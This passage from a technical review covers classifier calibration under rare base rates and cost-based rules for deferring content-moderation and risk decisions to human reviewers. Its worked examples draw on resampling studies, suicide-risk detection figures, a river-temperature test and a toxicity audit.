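Without the correction, reviewers first see the posts that contain no evidence either way. The highest-probability score relies on calibration, as Heng and Soh (2025) note in *Know When to Abstain*, and a shifted base rate makes the model miscalibrated. The uncorrected model very confidently flags the post with a likelihood ratio of 20 as a threat, but about five in six such flags are wrong.

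The new base rate is often unknown. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the unlabelled new cases. Their procedure starts with the training shares as its estimate and corrects every output to match. It then takes the average corrected probability of each class as the new estimate of that class's share, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. They tested it on artificial data with two equally common classes in training and a different mix in each test set. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, the procedure estimated its share at 14.7% on average. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true share.

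No class in those test sets was rarer than 10%. The same overestimate of 4.7 percentage points would matter much more on the platform, where it would raise the estimated base rate from 1% to 5.7% and the post's probability from 17% to 55%.

The correction also assumes that only the shares of the classes have changed. If a crisis brings more threats and also changes how they are worded, the old likelihood ratios no longer hold and the formula gives the wrong answer.

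### Resampling and class weights

Designers often shift the base rate to give a rare class more influence on the model. With 100 threats and 9,900 safe posts, they can balance the training data by discarding 9,800 safe posts (undersampling) or by including each threat 99 times (oversampling). SMOTE instead creates artificial threats by interpolating between real ones. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged but counts each error on a threat 99 times. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025) note in *Balancing the Scales* that resampling and weighting are closely related and can be equivalent in the limit.

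The effect of a weight follows from the usual training loss. Take a group of posts of which a share p are threats, and let q be the probability that the model gives them. With a weight of w on threats, the average loss is

−[w × p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)].

The expected weighted loss is smallest when q ÷ (1 − q) = w × p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the true probability of the rare class, q is the model's predicted probability, and w is the weight on that class. The weight therefore multiplies the odds by w. With w = 99, a true probability of 17% leads to a prediction of 95%, the same as with balanced data.

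Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, measured the distortion on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and on three balanced versions. They report the calibration intercept, which is roughly how far the logarithm of the predicted odds must move to match the patients' actual outcomes. It should be zero, and a negative value means the model overstates the risk. If balancing changed only the base rate, the intercept would equal the logarithm of the true prior odds. The table compares that prediction with the results for three of the models.

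| Task and model | Base rate | Predicted intercept | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

For coronary disease, the match is almost exact. All three balanced models overstate the odds about eightfold, so a patient with an 11% risk gets a prediction of around 50%. They also ranked patients no better than the model trained on the original data. Across all the tasks, Andersen and colleagues found at best negligible gains in ranking from balancing.

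The other two models use many decision trees, and the formula fits them less well. Undersampling again shifts the odds by about the predicted amount, but SMOTE and, in intensive care, oversampling shift them much less. In those cases, the full correction would leave the probabilities far too low. Other results are even less consistent with the formula. For two of the ten tasks, even the model trained on the original data had an intercept below −2.7.

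Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tried the correction after SMOTE and found it did not help. Gradient boosting's average expected calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and its error on one data set more than doubled. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. That cannot explain the intensive care result for oversampling, which only adds copies. The model in that case may have memorised the copied patients without raising its estimates much for new ones.

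Memorisation may also explain why class weighting had so little effect on calibration in Liu's tests on five data sets, raising the average calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.058. Liu takes this as a reason to prefer weighting to resampling. But some of the models were random forests whose trees could grow until each leaf held a single class, and weighting does not change the predicted probabilities in such a leaf. A logistic regression, which cannot memorise individual cases as easily, would show much more of the distortion given by the formula.

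Undersampling was worst, with an average calibration error of 0.186. On a data set with only 34 positive cases among 2,417, it raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training sets of about 50 cases, because another model trained on an equally small sample did just as badly. But that sample was also balanced, so the error could come from the shortage of examples, the shifted base rate, or both. The shift alone could explain all of it, since a model that gives every case a 50% probability when only 1.4% are positive has a calibration error of nearly 0.49. A small sample with the original proportions would be a fairer control, but 50 cases would contain fewer than one positive on average.

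Recalibrating on held-out data worked better than the formula. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the model's scores to the observed outcomes, reduced the average error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021. Andersen and colleagues advise training on the original data and moving the decision threshold instead, as Elkan recommended in 2001.

### Good calibration overall, poor calibration on the rare class

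Expected calibration error is a weak test when a class is rare. In Liu's data set with 34 positives, a model that gave every case a probability of zero would have an error of only 0.014.

The platform has the same problem. Suppose the classifier gives 1,000 of the platform's 10,000 posts a 1% chance of being a threat, when 8% of them are threats. The other 9,000 posts include 20 threats, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated on them. Its confidence that a post is safe is seven percentage points too high on a tenth of the posts, so the expected calibration error is 0.007, which looks excellent. Yet the classifier understates the risk eightfold in the group that contains 80 of the 100 threats.

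*Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) recommends checking each class separately, as its own yes-or-no problem, particularly when data is imbalanced. On the platform, this means checking whether 8% of the posts with a threat probability of 8% are threats. The check exposes errors in the probabilities of classes the model doesn't rank first, but the average gap over all 10,000 posts would still be only 0.007. Comparing totals shows the error more clearly, because the classifier's threat probabilities add up to 30 expected threats and there are actually 100.

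In an early paper on the problem, *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, Wallace and Dahabreh (2012) found that classifiers systematically underestimated the probability that rare-class cases belonged to that class, while appearing well calibrated overall. Averaging many models calibrated on balanced random samples greatly improved the rare-class estimates with little effect on overall calibration.

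One way to measure the problem is to split the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), into one score for true members of the rare class and another for all other cases. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the split score as measuring calibration by class. Prati and Johari (2026) are more careful in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, noting that Brier scores reflect both the model's calibration and how well it separates the cases.

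A classifier can score badly on a rare class even when its probabilities are correct, if its evidence is weak. Suppose it looks only for the wording with a likelihood ratio of 20. It gives a threat probability of 17% to posts with the wording and 0.8% to the rest, and both figures are exactly right. The average threat still gets a probability of only 4%, and the Brier score is 0.93 on the threats, close to the worst possible value of 1, compared with 0.0003 on the safe posts. Some of the underestimation that Wallace and Dahabreh describe may arise this way.

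*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested models that detect clinical conditions and found much higher Brier scores for patients who had a condition than for those who did not. It concluded that miscalibration in the positive class makes deferral less reliable. The gap in Brier scores alone would not prove that, although the paper reports similar trends with the expected calibration error. Giving more weight to positive cases in training lowered their Brier score but raised it for negative cases and overall, as one would expect if weighting mostly multiplies every patient's predicted odds of having the condition.

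### False alarms when one user in 700 is at risk

Low base rates also limit how far anyone can trust an alarm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that the service had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was over a million people a week.

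OpenAI's post gives no accuracy figures for its detector. The table shows how many alarms a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of true cases would raise per million users or messages, at two assumed false alarm rates.

| What it screens | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users (0.15% at risk) | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Users (0.15% at risk) | 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
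| Messages (0.05% with signs of risk) | 1% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |

With a false alarm rate of 1%, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90, which makes it far stronger evidence than the wording in the earlier example. Even so, seven in eight flagged users are not at risk. Across 800 million users, a 1% rate would produce about 8 million false alarms a week. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

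The same base-rate problem can distort the prevalence estimate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. If OpenAI counted every user its detector flagged, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would account for two-thirds of the reported 0.15%.

Detectors also miss content they should catch. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI reported that some content had escaped blocking, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. Lower thresholds catch more of these cases but also raise the false alarm rate, and each increase of 0.1 percentage points adds about 1,000 false alarms per million users.

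## Deferring by the expected cost of an error

Lowering a threshold catches more threats but raises more false alarms, so choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each additional threat caught. When every mistake has a loss of 1, Chow's rule cannot reflect that decision because it treats a missed threat and a false alarm as equally bad. The expected-cost rule assigns each kind of mistake its own loss. The system then defers a case when the loss from a review is smaller than the lowest expected loss among the actions it could take by itself.

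Suppose the platform assigns a cost of 100 to a missed threat, 5 to a false alarm, 1 to a mix-up between ordinary posts and spam, and 2 to a review. Only the ratios between these costs matter. Suppose also that reviewers are always right. Reviewer errors would raise the expected cost of deferral.

### The review band with two classes

Treat ordinary posts and spam as one safe class for now, and let p be the probability that a post is a threat. Dismissing the post has an expected cost of 100p, flagging it costs 5(1 − p), and a review costs 2. In general, write C_fn for the cost of a missed critical case, C_fp for a false alarm and C_h for a human review. Deferral is the cheapest option when

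C_fn × p > C_h and C_fp × (1 − p) > C_h,

which is the same as

C_h ÷ C_fn < p < 1 − C_h ÷ C_fp.

On the platform, the lower limit is 2 ÷ 100 = 2% and the upper limit is 1 − 2 ÷ 5 = 60%. The system dismisses posts below 2%, flags posts above 60% and sends the rest to reviewers.

With equal error costs of 1, the formula gives Chow's band from c to 1 − c, which is centred on 50%. Unequal costs shift the band, so a post with a 3% threat probability now goes to a reviewer even though the classifier is 97% sure it is safe. A post with a 70% threat probability is flagged without review, because the expected cost of flagging it is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

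Without reviewers, the system would switch from dismissing to flagging at p = 5 ÷ 105, or 4.8%, where both actions have an expected cost of 4.76. At any other p, one of them has an expected cost below 4.76, so a review that costs more than 4.76 would never be worthwhile. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) gives this limit as C_fn × C_fp ÷ (C_fn + C_fp).

The base rate affects the decision by changing p. With these error costs, if a post contained the wording whose likelihood ratio is 20, the system would flag it at a base rate of 10% (p = 69%), send it to a reviewer at 1% (p = 17%) and dismiss it at 0.1% (p just under 2%).

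### Costs for many classes

With more classes, the prices form a cost matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each action.

| True class | Label ordinary | Label spam | Label threat | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Spam | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Threat | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2 |

If C(k, j) is the cost of giving label j to a case of class k, then

expected cost of label j = C(1, j) × p₁ + C(2, j) × p₂ + … + C(K, j) × p_K.

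The smallest of these sums is the decision risk, the lowest expected cost of any automatic action. The system defers when the decision risk is greater than C_h. This is the general form of Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces the cost-based approach to Chow's 1970 paper.

Post 1 had probabilities of 0.50 for ordinary, 0.49 for spam and 0.01 for threat. Post 2 had 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08.

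| | Cost of "ordinary" | Cost of "spam" | Cost of "threat" | Decision risk | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 0.49 + 1.00 = 1.49 | 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50 | 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 | 1.49 | Label ordinary |
| Post 2 | 0.02 + 8.00 = 8.02 | 0.90 + 8.00 = 8.90 | 0.92 × 5 = 4.60 | 4.60 | Review |

This reverses the order given by the class-agnostic scores. With these costs, doubt between ordinary and spam can never justify a review by itself, because it adds at most 0.5 to the expected cost of an error. It can only lower the threat probability needed for a review, from 2% to about 1.5% when the remaining probability is split evenly between ordinary and spam.

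The automatic action with the lowest expected cost for post 2 is to flag it, although it is probably safe. A system that ignores costs when it labels posts will therefore lose money even if it defers the right ones. The earlier stream, for example, has 1,000 posts like post 1, 1,000 like post 2 and 8,000 that the classifier labels correctly.

| Posts reviewed | Label for the rest | Missed threats | False alarms | Spam mix-ups | Total cost, with reviews |
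|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like post 1 | Most probable | 80 | 0 | 20 | 10,020 |
| Like post 1 | Cheapest | 0 | 920 | 0 | 6,600 |
| None | Cheapest | 10 | 920 | 490 | 6,090 |
| Like post 2 | Cheapest | 10 | 0 | 490 | 3,490 |

Changing the labels alone saves 3,420, slightly more than the further 3,110 saved by reviewing the right posts. Reviewing posts like post 1 is worse than having no reviewers, because each review costs 2 and prevents errors worth only 1.49.

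### When there are too few reviewers

A platform with limited capacity should review the posts with the largest expected savings first. The saving from a review is the decision risk minus C_h, and the platform should stop when it runs out of reviewers or the saving reaches zero. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that this budget rule minimizes the total cost, and show that each extra review place is worth no more than the one before.

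With two classes, the saving is largest, at 2.76, when the threat probability is 4.8%. It falls to 2.50 at a probability of 10% and to 0.50 at 50%. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* reaches a very different conclusion for a fixed budget.

It sends reviewers the cases closest to 50%, which is right only if both kinds of error cost the same. The framework (2026) mentions weighted costs as an alternative goal.

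How much a review reduces expected cost also depends on what the system would do without one. If the system always uses the more probable label, it will dismiss a post with a 49% threat probability at an expected cost of 49, so posts near 50% return to the front of the queue. With unlimited reviewers, the review band runs from 2% to 60% either way. With few reviewers, the platform should first switch to the label with the lowest expected cost and then rank the posts.

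In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) calculate a break-even price per review for a whole system by dividing the error costs that deferral prevents by the number of reviews. Because this is an average, it can exceed the price of a review even when some reviews cost more than the errors they prevent. If the platform reviewed all 2,000 doubtful posts, it would prevent errors costing 6,090, or 3.05 per review, which is above the price of 2. But half of those reviews would go to posts like post 1, and skipping them would reduce the total cost from 4,000 to 3,490.

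*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can fix the error. On its benchmark, adding this factor made almost no difference on one measure when reviewers could check 20% of answers, but helped on another. The gain depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

### One threshold for each class

*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) derives a rule with two thresholds for classifiers that output a score instead of a reliable probability. Tortorella multiplied the rate of each outcome by its cost and by the base rate of the class, then added the results to get the expected cost. This sum splits into two parts, each depending on only one threshold, so a designer can optimize the thresholds separately.

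Both thresholds come from the ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases falsely flagged as the threshold varies. For each threshold, the costs and base rates determine the slope of a line, and the best threshold is at the point where that line touches the outer edge of the curve. If the lower threshold comes out above the upper one, deferral doesn't reduce the expected cost.

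Tortorella tested seven sets of costs on diabetes records from 768 women, with the cost of deferring a case fixed at 12.5. When a missed case of diabetes cost 50 and a false alarm cost 25, deferral was never worthwhile. Doubling both error costs made it worthwhile for scores from 0.20 to 0.25, and raising them to 400 and 200 widened the range to 0.10 to 0.90. If the scores had been calibrated probabilities, the narrower range would have been 0.30 to 0.375. The difference could come from poor calibration or from chance, since the ROC curve used only about 77 patients.

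Santos-Pereira and Pires (2005), in *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves*, connected Tortorella's method to a generalized version of Chow's rule. The two lead to the same decisions when the costs are the same and the probabilities are exact, but can differ when the probabilities are estimated. Marrocco, Molinara and Tortorella (2007), in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, concluded from experiments that Chow's rule is inappropriate when those estimates are unreliable.

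Class-specific thresholds can also be useful when all errors cost the same. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) introduced them to correct for errors in estimated probabilities. If a classifier is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, no single threshold defers the right cases from both, but a higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second can.

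Fumera and colleagues tested the idea on 10,944 pixels from images of farmland with five types of land cover. At every rejection rate up to 20%, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's single threshold. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to measure accuracy. Five thresholds can overfit the test data more than one can, so the real advantage was probably smaller.

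### Why the rule needs no separate uncertainty score

The expected-cost rule uses only class probabilities and costs. If the probabilities are calibrated and the costs are known, a separate uncertainty score adds nothing to the decision.

For example, suppose five versions of a model all give a post a 3% chance of being a threat. For another post, four versions give 0% and one gives 15%, so the average is also 3%. The second post has much more epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt due to the model's limited knowledge. But if 3% is the right probability for both, dismissing either has an expected cost of 3, and both should go to a reviewer.

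Disagreement between the versions is useful if it shows that the 3% is wrong for some posts. Perhaps 5% of the posts on which the versions disagree are threats, compared with 1% of those on which they agree. The system should then use these rates as its probabilities and still decide by expected cost, which would send the first group to reviewers and dismiss the second.

A designer could also train a second model to predict the classifier's loss directly, without using class probabilities. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on small photographs in ten classes. The classifier was weak, with an average loss of 1.30. Estimating its loss on each photograph from a stronger network's class probabilities gave an average error of 0.28, compared with 1.09 for the best model that predicted the loss directly.

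Recalibrating the stronger network's probabilities raised the error from 0.28 to 1.71, so a standard correction can make cost estimates worse. The ten classes are equally common in this dataset, so the results might differ for a rare class.

### Who sets the costs

The cost of a review is fairly easy to measure from wages and time, but assigning a cost to a missed death threat is partly a moral judgment, and published studies often just assume a figure. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) say in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* that error costs are usually unknown in practice.

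The review band can be very sensitive to these figures.

| Missed threat | False alarm | Review | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 2% to 60% |
| 50 | 5 | 2 | 4% to 60% |
| 500 | 5 | 2 | 0.4% to 60% |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 2% to 33% |
| 100 | 20 | 2 | 2% to 90% |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 4% to 20% |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | None |

The cost of a missed threat affects only the lower limit, and the cost of a false alarm affects only the upper one. Raising the cost of a review narrows the band from both sides. At a miss cost of 500, the lower limit falls below the 1% base rate, so even a post with no evidence either way goes to a reviewer. Pietraszek also found that the cost of a review strongly affected how many cases his classifiers deferred, so he suggested capping the share of cases reviewed when that cost is uncertain.

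Small errors in the assumed cost of a missed threat do limited damage. If the platform sets this cost at 50 when the true figure is 100, it wrongly dismisses posts with threat probabilities between 2% and 4%. Dismissing one of these posts has a true expected cost of at most 4, compared with 2 for a review. But if the platform sets the cost at 10, it will dismiss a post with a 19% threat probability, at a true expected cost of 19.

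Gupta (2026) varied the costs of human sorting and wrong assignments in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, which studies a system that sends support tickets to one of eight teams. The main analysis assumed a cost of 1 for human sorting and 5 for any wrong team. In 14 of 16 cost combinations, a policy chosen on separate data beat both automating everything and reviewing everything. Gupta chose a new policy for each combination, so the test shows that deferral is useful across many costs, but not what happens when the assumed costs are wrong.

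Guan and colleagues cap the share of each class that the system may defer, instead of assigning costs to errors. On data with 335 positive cases and 3,842 negative ones, they compared this with Pietraszek's method, which had a single cap for all cases and, in this test, equal error costs. With caps of 30%, the new method caught 83% of the positive cases it kept, while Pietraszek's caught 26%. But Pietraszek's method had deferred 73% of the positive cases, and the new method only 28%. The gap is much smaller when measured across all positive cases, of which the new method missed about 12% and Pietraszek's about 20%.

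Any review band of this kind still implies how costly each type of error is relative to a review, even if nobody wrote those costs down. A platform that reviews posts with an estimated threat probability between 10% and 90% is acting as if a missed threat and a false alarm each cost ten times as much as a review. Working out these implied costs is a simple way to check whether an existing threshold is reasonable.

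### How hard it is to estimate a 1% risk

High miss costs make the rule depend on very small probabilities. On the platform, an error of one percentage point in the threat probability changes the estimated cost of dismissing a post by 1, which is half the cost of a review. With the classifier that gave a 1% threat probability to 1,000 posts, 8% of which were threats, dismissing each post would appear to cost about 1 but would really cost about 8. The system would therefore dismiss all 1,000 without review and miss 80 threats.

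Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of data. If 2 of 200 similar posts are threats, the estimated risk is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. This interval includes the 2% threshold, so the platform can't tell whether to review these posts. With 10 threats among 1,000 posts, the interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%, just low enough to justify dismissing them. The platform's whole stream of 10,000 posts contains only 100 threats.

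Gupta's results show how miscalibration can move the best threshold. At the main costs, the system should decide a ticket itself if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. But for a simple text classifier, a confidence threshold of 0.60 gave a cost of 0.461 per ticket on the data used to choose it, compared with 0.537 for 0.80. The classifier was probably underconfident, meaning that its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 were right more than 60% of the time. On new tickets, the 0.60 threshold reduced the cost per ticket from 0.763 without deferral to 0.472.

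Calibration isn't enough if the probabilities don't distinguish between cases. In one of Gupta's tests, GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence of 1.00 but was right only 46% of the time. Recalibration changed every confidence to 0.48, which was close to the model's actual accuracy but below the rule's threshold of 0.80, so the rule sent every ticket to a person.

The system only has to determine which side of each threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. Charoenphakdee and colleagues therefore train classifiers for deferral without estimating probabilities. The platform could train one classifier to predict whether the threat probability is above 2% by counting missed threats 49 times as heavily as false alarms. It could train another to predict whether the probability is above 60%.

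Two such classifiers may give contradictory results, with one placing a post below 2% and the other above 60%. Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, prevent this by training both boundaries together so they can't cross. They point out that estimating probabilities is harder than separating classes. A classifier still needs enough threats in its training data to learn where the 2% boundary lies.

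### A test on river temperatures

Yu and colleagues tested whether extra uncertainty signals reduce the cost of deferral. Their classifier used weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. They trained it on 1,086 days before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, all between August and November. For illustration, they set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. The simulated reviewer in the main comparison made no mistakes.

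Their system, EcoTrust, uses six groups of signals, including confidence, entropy, disagreement between models and distance from the training data, to estimate the chance that the classifier's label is wrong. It defers a "cool" label when the estimated chance of an error is above 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01, and a "warm" label when that chance is above 1 ÷ 3 = 0.333. EcoTrust therefore defers when the estimated probability of a warm day is between 1% and 67%.

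EcoTrust gave a wrong label a higher risk than a correct one in 88.9% of random pairs, slightly better than the 86.9% for plain confidence. But it had a higher cost than the baseline that the researchers call Chow's rule.

| Policy | Cost per day | Days reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable label, no review | about 2.63 | 0% |
| Review every day | 1.000 | 100% |
| Cost-based threshold, no review | 0.596 | 0% |
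| EcoTrust | 0.567 | 44.0% |
| Chow's rule | 0.416 | 31.0% |

Most of the saving came from accounting for costs when choosing the label. The reported costs imply that the classifier missed 30 warm days and raised 58 false alarms when it used the most probable label. Moving the threshold reduced the cost by more than three-quarters without any reviews. EcoTrust then reviewed 44% of days and reduced the cost by only another 5%.

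Extra reviews account for 0.13 of the 0.151 gap in daily cost between EcoTrust and Chow's rule. The remaining error costs are so low that each policy can have missed at most one warm day. Since a single miss adds 0.083 to the daily cost, one miss more or fewer could change the gap by over half. Yu and colleagues suggest that EcoTrust struggled to estimate risks near 1% from 1,195 training cases, of which only about 98 were errors.

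The paper doesn't state how its version of Chow's rule sets the threshold. If it uses a single threshold for every day, a class-agnostic rule did better than a class-specific one. If it applies the two cost-based thresholds to the classifier's own probabilities, the baseline is the expected-cost rule with no extra uncertainty score, and its lower cost supports the argument that such a score is unnecessary. The experiment gives a reason to doubt the value of the extra signals here, but it can't show whether class-specific thresholds are better than a single one.

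In a fairer comparison, both methods used the same calibration data. Yu and colleagues built a second risk estimate from only the classifier's confidence and predicted class, and tested it with 12 other classifiers. Both this simpler estimate and the full set of signals had a lower cost than Chow's rule for six of the 12. The full set had a lower cost than the simpler estimate for seven, but its average cost was 0.008 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.017. Most of EcoTrust's benefit over raw confidence therefore seems to come from recalibrating by class.

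EcoTrust helped much more when the probabilities were badly wrong. With a classifier that the researchers had deliberately made overconfident, EcoTrust reduced the daily cost from 1.478 under Chow's rule to 0.566. They also applied the original classifier to ten other river stations, where it was wrong between 34% and 83% of the time. EcoTrust's check for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station and sent them all to review. This policy had the lowest cost at eight stations, and Chow's rule did not have the lowest cost at any. Simply reviewing everything at a new station would have done equally well.

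The river data test unequal costs but not rarity, since 55% of the test days were warm. At that base rate, the system can put the risk below 1% and keep a "cool" label only if the evidence is about 120 times as common on cool days as on warm ones. On the platform, where the base rate is 1% and the threshold is 2%, the system dismisses a post unless its content is at least twice as common among threats as among safe posts. A rare threat with nothing unusual in its wording would therefore get no review, even with perfect calibration and the right error costs.

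## Ambiguity, human disagreement and decision risk in content moderation

Content moderation often has no objective measurement to settle whether a comment breaks the rules, and people who read the same comment disagree. A platform can have three different reasons to send a post to a human reviewer: the model's probability is near 50%, human raters disagree about the post, or the automatic action is likely to cause serious harm.

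A comment can rank high on one of ambiguity, human disagreement and decision risk and low on another. Yadav's audit of a cheap commercial model, the source of the earlier calibration figures, set a cost of 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for a review. With these costs, the review band runs from a 10% to a 50% probability of being toxic, and a system without reviewers should remove any comment above 17%. The table applies these costs to three comments and, as Yadav does, treats the share of raters who call a comment toxic as its true probability of being toxic.

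| Comment | Model's probability | Raters who call it toxic | Automatic action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult in unfamiliar slang | 50% | 95% | Remove | 0.05 |
| Sarcastic insult | 96% | 59% | Remove | 0.41 |
| Remark that may be coded abuse | 15% | 15% | Leave up | 0.75 |

The model's prediction for the first comment is uncertain, but nearly all raters agree on the comment, and removing it is right. The second, a real comment from Yadav's data, thanks someone for showing that they lack a functioning brain. Raters split on it while the model's confidence is high, and removal still has a lower expected loss than a review. Only the third comment justifies a review, although the model's prediction clearly favors one label and most raters agree with that label.

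### Yadav's audit

Yadav used Civil Comments, a public collection that records what fraction of raters called each comment toxic. The 142,658 comments consisted of a random sample of 24,965 and a larger sample chosen to include more comments that raters disagreed on. The model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. The first was whether the comment was toxic, six were about kinds of toxicity such as threats and insults, and three were about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

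These answers gave two uncertainty scores. Native confidence ranks comments by how close their raw toxicity probability is to 50%, with the closest first. Decomposition spread is the average entropy of the six answers about kinds of toxicity, so it is high when the model is unsure about several of them.

To test how well each score identified human disagreement, Yadav defined the quarter of comments with the most evenly split raters as contested. Native confidence ranked a contested comment above an uncontested one in only 46% of random pairs, slightly worse than chance. Decomposition spread did so in 75%. But a list of toxic words reached 70%, which suggests that much of this task is telling mildly toxic comments from harmless ones. On 7,599 comments from a hate speech collection, the spread reached only 52%, barely better than chance. For Perspective, Google's specialist toxicity classifier,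 the classifier's own confidence tracked disagreement better than the spread of its answers did.

The cost results were very different. Yadav sent more and more comments to reviewers in the order given by each score, and let the system decide the rest. The area under the cost–coverage curve summarizes the cost across all coverage levels, so a smaller area is better.

| Ranking | Area under the curve |
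|---|---|
| Oracle (perfect ranking) | 0.417 |
| Native confidence | 0.504 |
| Expected decision risk | 0.505 |
| Decomposition spread | 0.542 |
| Random order | 0.546 |
| Closeness to 50% after recalibration | 0.554 |

The score that was best at finding disagreement did almost nothing to reduce decision risk. Native confidence achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random order, although Yadav describes it as close to the oracle.

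The last row is the symmetric score that many systems use, computed from better probabilities, and it did worse than random order. A comment with a true 50% chance of being toxic lies on the upper edge of the review band. Removing it has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as reviewing it, so a review has no net benefit. The expected cost of deciding automatically, or decision risk, is slightly higher just below 50% and slightly lower just above it, and it peaks at 0.83 at a probability of 17%. The result for random order implies that the average comment has a decision risk above 0.5, so a queue that starts at 50% uses its first reviews on comments with below-average risk.

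Native confidence applies the same formula to the raw probabilities, and it succeeded because those probabilities were miscalibrated. When the model gave a comment a 50% chance of being toxic, the recalibrated figure was only 24%. At 24%, the expected loss is 0.76 for removing the comment and 1.20 for leaving it up, so the decision risk is close to its peak. The comments the model appeared most unsure about therefore happened to have high decision risk. Recalibration kept the comments in the same order of toxicity but changed which were nearest to 50%. A platform that recalibrated but kept its old deferral formula would have made its review queue worse, with the area rising from 0.504 to 0.554.

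Yadav recommends ranking by expected decision risk when calibrated probabilities are available, and treats distance from the 17% threshold as equivalent. The two rankings gave almost the same area here, but they can differ. Comments at 2% and 31% are about equally far from the threshold, yet their decision risks are 0.10 and 0.69.

### Other costs and the limits of the audit

Yadav then varied the costs, setting a miss at 2, 3, 5, 8 or 10 times the cost of a wrong removal and trying three costs for a review. Native confidence beat decomposition spread in 12 of the 15 combinations, losing only when a miss cost twice as much as a wrong removal. However, both rankings send the same number of comments to review at any given coverage, so the review cost can't change which one does better. The 15 combinations therefore amount to only five tests, of which native confidence won four.

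The one loss can also be explained by how decision risk changes with the cost of a miss. If a miss costs 2, a comment at 24% has a decision risk of 0.48, slightly below the 0.50 of a comment that splits raters evenly. If a miss costs 3, the risk of the comment at 24% rises to 0.72, while that of the evenly split comment stays at 0.50. The sweep did not include expected decision risk, so it doesn't measure how much a platform would lose by relying on native confidence when the costs change.

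The audit shows that a symmetric score can fail, but it doesn't test a rare critical class. For 37% of the comments, most raters chose toxic, and the costs depended only on overall toxicity, even though one of the questions was about threats. Because the review band started at 10%, distinguishing a 1% risk from a 3% risk would not have changed any decision.

Using rater fractions as the truth also determines part of the result in advance, because a comment that splits raters evenly has a decision risk of exactly 0.5 by definition, whatever harm it might do. Yadav acknowledges that an even split may reflect a conflict of values instead of a 50% chance of an objectively wrong action. Finally, the audit covered only one version of one anonymized product, and another model's errors might not align with the costs in the same way.

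### Why review a contested post that saves no cost?

The expected-cost calculation does not account for who should decide a disputed question. Yadav warns that a platform which picks posts for review by model confidence can systematically hide satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language from the people best placed to judge them. If the system removes every such comment at a cost of 0.41, the total cost may be acceptable even though one community loses a way of speaking that nobody at the platform chose to ban.

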